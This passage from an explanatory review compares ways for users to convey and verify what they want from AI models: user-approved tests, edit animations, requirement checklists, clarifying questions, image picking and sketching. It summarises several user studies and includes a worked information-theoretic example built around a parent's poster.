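The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, as are both reductions in mental load. The other differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance.

This is a large gain from two short answers, but the researchers had made sure the tests caught at least one faulty program. Participants who answered correctly then had only three or four programs left to inspect. The tests a model writes for an ordinary request may be less useful.

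People made more mistakes on unusual inputs when they had to supply the result themselves than when they were asked to approve one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone shown the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. A wrong answer like this removes every correct program, so users need a way to skip a test they are unsure about. People might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it.

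In larger experiments on short Python problems, a simulated user judged the tests. GPT-4-32k's first program was correct 67.1% of the time without tests, 81.6% after one test, and 83.7% after five. Because the simulated user never made a mistake, these figures are an upper limit for the models used, which are now old.

This method finds only mistakes that some candidate programs make and others don't. If all eight crash on an empty list, testing that case won't distinguish between them. A few approved examples leave most inputs unchecked. A general rule covers more of them, but it can be wrong. Lahiri describes a rule for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The rule required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri notes that only the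 user can finally say whether a specification is correct.

### Showing what changed

After an edit, the user has to check that the model made the requested change and that it changed nothing else. Marking the differences means the user doesn't have to compare the two versions from memory. *AInimation* (Wu and Masson, 2026) presents animations that show how a prompt turns into a response. For example, when a model corrects a text, deleted characters appear in red as they fade out, and new ones appear in green as they fade in.

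Sixteen people estimated how many words or objects the model had added and removed. For corrected text, their estimates were off by a total of 1.9 with the animation and 7.8 without it. For edited pictures, they were off by 0.3 with it and 1.3 without it. Trials with and without the animation lasted equally long, so people had more time with the finished response when there was no animation. However, the response disappeared three seconds after the animation ended, and a person with unlimited time would make fewer mistakes. The study compared the animation with an unmarked response, so it doesn't show that animation works better than ordinary coloured highlighting.

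When participants saw the animation, they were also 0.62 points more confident, on a five-point scale, that the model had followed an instruction. Every response in that experiment had in fact followed the instruction, although participants were told it might not have, so the result doesn't show whether animations help people notice when a model hasn't followed an instruction. An aid that also raised confidence in wrong answers would be harmful.

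Highlighting changes should work well for catching the drift that builds up over repeated edits, provided the user compares the latest version with the original. It can't reveal something missing from both versions, such as a date that was never on the poster.

### Checking each requirement separately

An output that meets most requirements can look good overall and still break one that matters. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts with 19 requirements, it missed about three per output. A user or a program can look for missed requirements by turning the request into yes-or-no questions and answering them one at a time.

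A model can draft the list. *RubricBench* (2026) includes instructions for breaking a request into testable items, including implied ones such as answering every part of a question. But the list needs checking too. Under the guidelines in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), people look for items that are vague, missing, out of date, invented or wrongly paraphrased, as when an item says "unordered list" but the user asked for an ordered one. The parent's list might include "the upper right corner is empty" and "the cello has four strings", but not "the poster looks right", which is too vague to check.

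People can then assign each item to the person or program that checks it best. Several participants in Shankar and colleagues' study pointed out that people judge word counts badly, while a line of code counts words exactly. Exact counts are useful because *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports that models have difficulty keeping to limits on total words and on words per sentence. The person giving a toast is the one to judge whether it sounds warm.

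Automatic checks also make mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an audit of 55,962 failures recorded by 30 such checks, of which 10.2% were discrepancies. Most of these came from notes that models had added to their answers. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j", then break the rule by adding a note that it had avoided "j". The audit covered only recorded failures, so the 10.2% doesn't include outputs that passed when they should have failed. A user who sees only "failed" might throw away a good essay, so a checking tool should show the passage that caused the failure.

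Checking each requirement separately can also miss problems in how the parts fit together. A poster may have the girl at the left, a yellow lamp and an empty corner, and still be too crowded to read. And a list drawn from the request can't include a requirement the user doesn't know about, such as a margin for a printer that trims the edges. Reviewing the whole output at least once gives the user a chance to notice what the list is missing and add it.

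## Comparing the methods by effort, information and evidence

A parent who finds that a poster has the wrong drawing style can pick another candidate, reword the prompt, answer a question, attach an old poster or draw on the page. These actions differ in how much effort they take and how much information they give the model about the goal.

### How much one action can tell the model

Information is measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so a choice among $N$ equally likely options gives $\log_2 N$ bits. Picking one of two posters gives 1 bit, one of four gives 2, and one of twenty gives about 4.3. Comparing twenty posters may take five times as long as comparing four, but the pick gives only about twice as much information. If the parent can mark every poster they like, four posters allow 16 different answers, which raises the limit from 2 bits to 4.

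A yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit of information, and less if the model could have predicted it. If 80% of parents would say yes, the answer gives 0.72 bits on average, compared with 0.08 bits if 99% would.

A typed line can state several details at once, but the model may misread it. Suppose a detail has four equally likely values, so a perfect reader would learn 2 bits from it. If the model uses the right value 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the information that gets through is

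$$2 - (0.47 + 0.1\log_2 3) \approx 1.37$$

The 0.47 is the uncertainty about whether the model followed the detail, and the last term is the uncertainty about which wrong value it used if it did not. A 10% error rate therefore loses almost a third of the information. Even so, a line that states four details conveys about 5.5 bits, more than picking one of twenty posters.

A drawing can carry even more information. If each edge of a box can lie on any of 32 grid lines, the parent can draw 246,016 different boxes, which is almost 18 bits. But the parent doesn't care about most of that precision, and bits don't measure how much a detail matters. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made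 of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more, even if both answers are equally hard to guess.

### The poster by each method

Suppose the poster has ten open details, each with four equally likely values, for a total of 20 bits. The parent can state the girl's position, the empty corner, her age and her clothes. They know how the lamp should glow and how the girl should pose but can't describe either. They would recognise the right drawing style and background if they saw them. They haven't thought about the paper size or the margin that the printer trims.

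| Method | What the parent does | Actions | Details settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and refinement | Types one line, then corrects anything the model missed | 1, plus corrections | 4 | Glow, pose, style, background, paper, margin |
| Written questions | Answers a question about each detail they can state | 4 | 4 | The same six |
| Candidates | Picks from four posters, eight times, with one detail varying each time | 8 | 8 | Paper, margin |
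| Inference | Attaches old posters and the printer's instructions | 2 | 2 | Everything else |
| Structured controls | Draws two boxes and a stick figure, and adds a photo of the lamp | 4 | 4 | Age, clothes, style, background, paper, margin |

These are best cases. If the model follows each typed detail 90% of the time, the parent will need at least one correction about a third of the time. To make eight picks, the parent has to compare 32 posters, and the system has to vary the right detail each time. Answering written questions settles no more details than typing one line and takes four actions instead of one, but the parent doesn't have to remember the details unprompted. If they would have forgotten the girl's age, their typed line would settle only three details.

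### Questions compared with written prompts

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of learning what people want. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

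Some participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences. Others responded to GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. For articles only, two more groups judged real articles, chosen either at random or to cover varied topics. Each group had 19 to 31 people. Participants then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 used their earlier responses to predict their answers. The score was how much those responses raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, compared with having no information about the person.

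GPT-4's questions and examples beat user-written prompts in six of the ten settings the researchers counted, or seven when speed was also included in the score. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts in every setting, although the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. Participants generally found them less mentally demanding than writing a prompt.

The yes-or-no questions did reliably well despite having the lowest limit on information. One likely reason is that they are quick to answer and raise matters the user hadn't considered. Another is that people could say more than yes or no. When asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters, one participant allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs, an answer that conveys more than one bit.

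People also overestimated their own prompts. Those who described their taste in articles rated the coverage of their description 5.3 out of 7, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". On email addresses, the written prompts did slightly worse than no information, though this could be noise.

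If people construct preferences while answering, as Slovic argues, GPT-4's questions might have changed what participants wanted. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people who had answered the questions with those of people who had written prompts, and saw no such shift. But the participants were judging cases rather than making something, and those who wrote prompts never saw an output to react to.

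Later work shows that the number of questions is a poor measure of either effort or information. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover details missing from image descriptions by questioning a simulated user. They then had 76 people try to reproduce photographs over 456 rounds, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. Participants could stop answering at any time.

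| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model's questions were longer and less often yes-or-no. People gave longer answers and got closer to the photograph in less time, although both gains in similarity were small. This is consistent with the success of yes-or-no questions in the older study, because the participants here could answer open questions by looking at the photograph. Someone with only a vague idea of their taste may find yes-or-no questions much easier.

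### A checklist compared with questions

A user who already knows the details may not need the model to ask questions. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, May 2026) compared short prompts, prompts written with a checklist, and short prompts that told the model to ask questions first. The checklist covered the model's role or rules, the context, and the format of the answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each did eight tasks in summarising, explaining, planning and coding.

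| Average | Short prompt | Checklist | Questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score (0 to 8) | 5.67 | 7.50 | 6.67 |
| Turns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Tokens | 962 | 683 | 937 |

The checklist prompts were longer, but they saved tokens overall because the answers were shorter. In one case, Grok's answer to "Generate code for user input" was 4,676 tokens long, while its answer to the checklist version was 179.

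The two prompts contained different requests, though. The checklist version specified a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome, which wasn't in the short prompt. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a week for two with a budget, vegetarian food and no driving. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding missing details as well as the benefit of using a checklist, and a user who hasn't decided on a budget can't supply one.

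The study's own evaluators, one for each system, also scored the answers and decided when an answer was acceptable. No outside users took part, and the scoring was not blind. Nobody revised the short prompts after a weak answer, so taking only one turn doesn't show that they were efficient. The results reasonably support writing down what you know before starting, but they are weak evidence against asking questions first. With Claude, asking questions first even scored slightly higher than the checklist, at 7.38 against 7.25.

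### Pictures and drawings compared with text

Questions can also use pictures. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an uncertain and important feature, such as the main object in an app icon, and shows a picture of each option. All the pictures use the same random seed, so they differ mostly in the chosen feature. The user clicks one, and the system adds the answer to an editable list that it later uses to write the prompt.

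In a test with 128 people who each had their own idea for a picture, half used this system and half wrote prompts. System users rated its help in getting what they envisioned at 21.8 out of 28, compared with 18.2 for prompting. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. System users answered about eleven questions each and found 53% of them useful. They chose "Other" in only 4.59% of answers, which could mean that the options were good or that typing an alternative was too much trouble. Nobody else judged the pictures, so the study shows that people felt better understood, but not how closely the pictures matched their ideas.

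In a separate test on 29 professional design tasks with a simulated user, asking questions at all seemed to matter more than choosing the best ones, at least on similarity to the target image. The original prompts scored 0.471 on this measure, and automatic rewriting raised the score to 0.513. Ordinary questions raised it to 0.596, and the system's more carefully selected questions raised it to 0.613.

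Picking whole images also compares well with writing prompts or feedback. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) presents a system in which users only mark the images they prefer. The system keeps the prompts behind those images, moves the rejected prompts closer to them, and tries new variations. Participants reached satisfying results in fewer rounds and less time than with a prompt-editing tool or a system that took written feedback, and they reported lower mental effort. Picking also beat rewriting the prompt in the image steering study. Because the newer system changes only the prompt, it doesn't need access to the image model's internal noise.

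Whether text or a pen is better for editing an existing picture depends on the edit. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, Park, George and colleagues (2026) had 30 designers and design students make seven kinds of edit with text, with a pen, and with both. Turning an object took 16.9 seconds with the pen and 30.3 with text. The pen was also faster for the other spatial edits, but not for adding an object or changing its shape. When both were available, 27 of the 30 participants used both to add an object, typically drawing where it should go and typing what it was.

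Participants rated the combination highest for expressing what they wanted. The times exclude any thinking before the first mark or keystroke, and the study didn't measure whether the finished pictures were right. Text users also selected areas with a mouse, so part of the difference may come from the pen itself.

### The methods side by side

Nobody seems to have tested all five methods on one task with the same people, so the last column of this table compares studies that used different tasks and measures.

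| Method | What the user must know | What the user does | What it repairs | How it fails | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates | What they like on sight | Compares and picks | Details that are hard to describe | The candidates are too alike, or none is right | Vafa and colleagues: picking beat rewriting prompts in a test with 500 people |
| Refinement | What is wrong with the output | Rewords the prompt or edits the result | Visible mistakes | Other parts change, or an early wrong guess persists | Jahani and colleagues: with 1,893 people, adapting prompts gave about half of a newer model's small advantage |
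| Clarifying questions | The answer, or which option fits | Answers | Details the user could give but left out | The user can't answer, or the model asks too much | Pranav M R and colleagues: better questions brought 76 people closer to a target with fewer answers |
| Inference from context | Which files are relevant | Gives access to them | Requirements the user doesn't know about | The evidence is missing, or the model ignores it or oversteps | Liu and colleagues: annotators judged that agents could have inferred 52% of the requirements users added later |
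| Structured controls | The position, shape, amount or format | Draws, selects or sets a value | Details that need precision | The control doesn't cover the need, or the model follows it loosely | The DirectGPT study: selecting what to change halved the time per task for 12 people |

Unlike the evidence for the other methods, the evidence for inference shows how often an agent had something to find. It does not show that users got better results than they would have by answering questions.

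### Combining methods, and in what order

The parent can settle all ten details of the poster in seven actions by using each method where it works. They attach the old posters and the printer's instructions, type one line, add a photo of the lamp and a stick figure for the pose, and pick a style and a background. If they also draw boxes for the girl and the empty corner, instead of relying on the model to follow "at the left", the total is nine actions.

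The files should come first, because they can make some questions unnecessary. If last year's poster shows the paper size, the model doesn't need to ask about it.

If users don't yet know what they want, the model should show them contrasting options before asking about details. Kim and colleagues found that simulated users responded to concrete options when they couldn't answer an open question. The first few posters should therefore have obviously different settings, such as a stage, a living room and a plain background. Asking about the curtains first wastes time if the parent then chooses the plain background.

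One participant in Wen and colleagues' study worked from broad choices to narrow ones. Starting with a 21-word description of a bedroom, the participant first chose a modern minimalist style, then the wall colours, and finally the material of the side tables. After six rounds of pictures, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included a contrast between pastel walls and bright pop art that was not in the first description.

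Layout should usually come before style. If the parent perfects the ink lines and the lamp's glow and then moves the girl, the model may redraw much of the picture and lose that work. If the parent starts with a layout drawing, they can change the style later by sending the same drawing with a different description. Most of the designers in Park and colleagues' study also preferred to sketch positions first and add words afterwards, but the study didn't test whether the opposite order gives worse pictures.

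A system could also ask questions first and then let the user pick images. The picking system by Li, Liao and Holz relies on the first prompt to name the essential objects, since finding a missing one by picking would take a long search. Questions could establish that the poster needs a cello before the parent starts picking styles. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest combining their questions with this system, but they haven't tested the combination.

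Each extra method has drawbacks. Some designers disliked switching between pen and keyboard, and some repeated the same instruction with both because they weren't sure the system had interpreted it correctly. Answering questions can also make people check the result less carefully, so the parent should still check the details they were asked about. Nine actions may be worthwhile for a poster that will hang all over town. For a notice on the classroom door, the parent could attach last year's poster, type one line and pick the best of four results.
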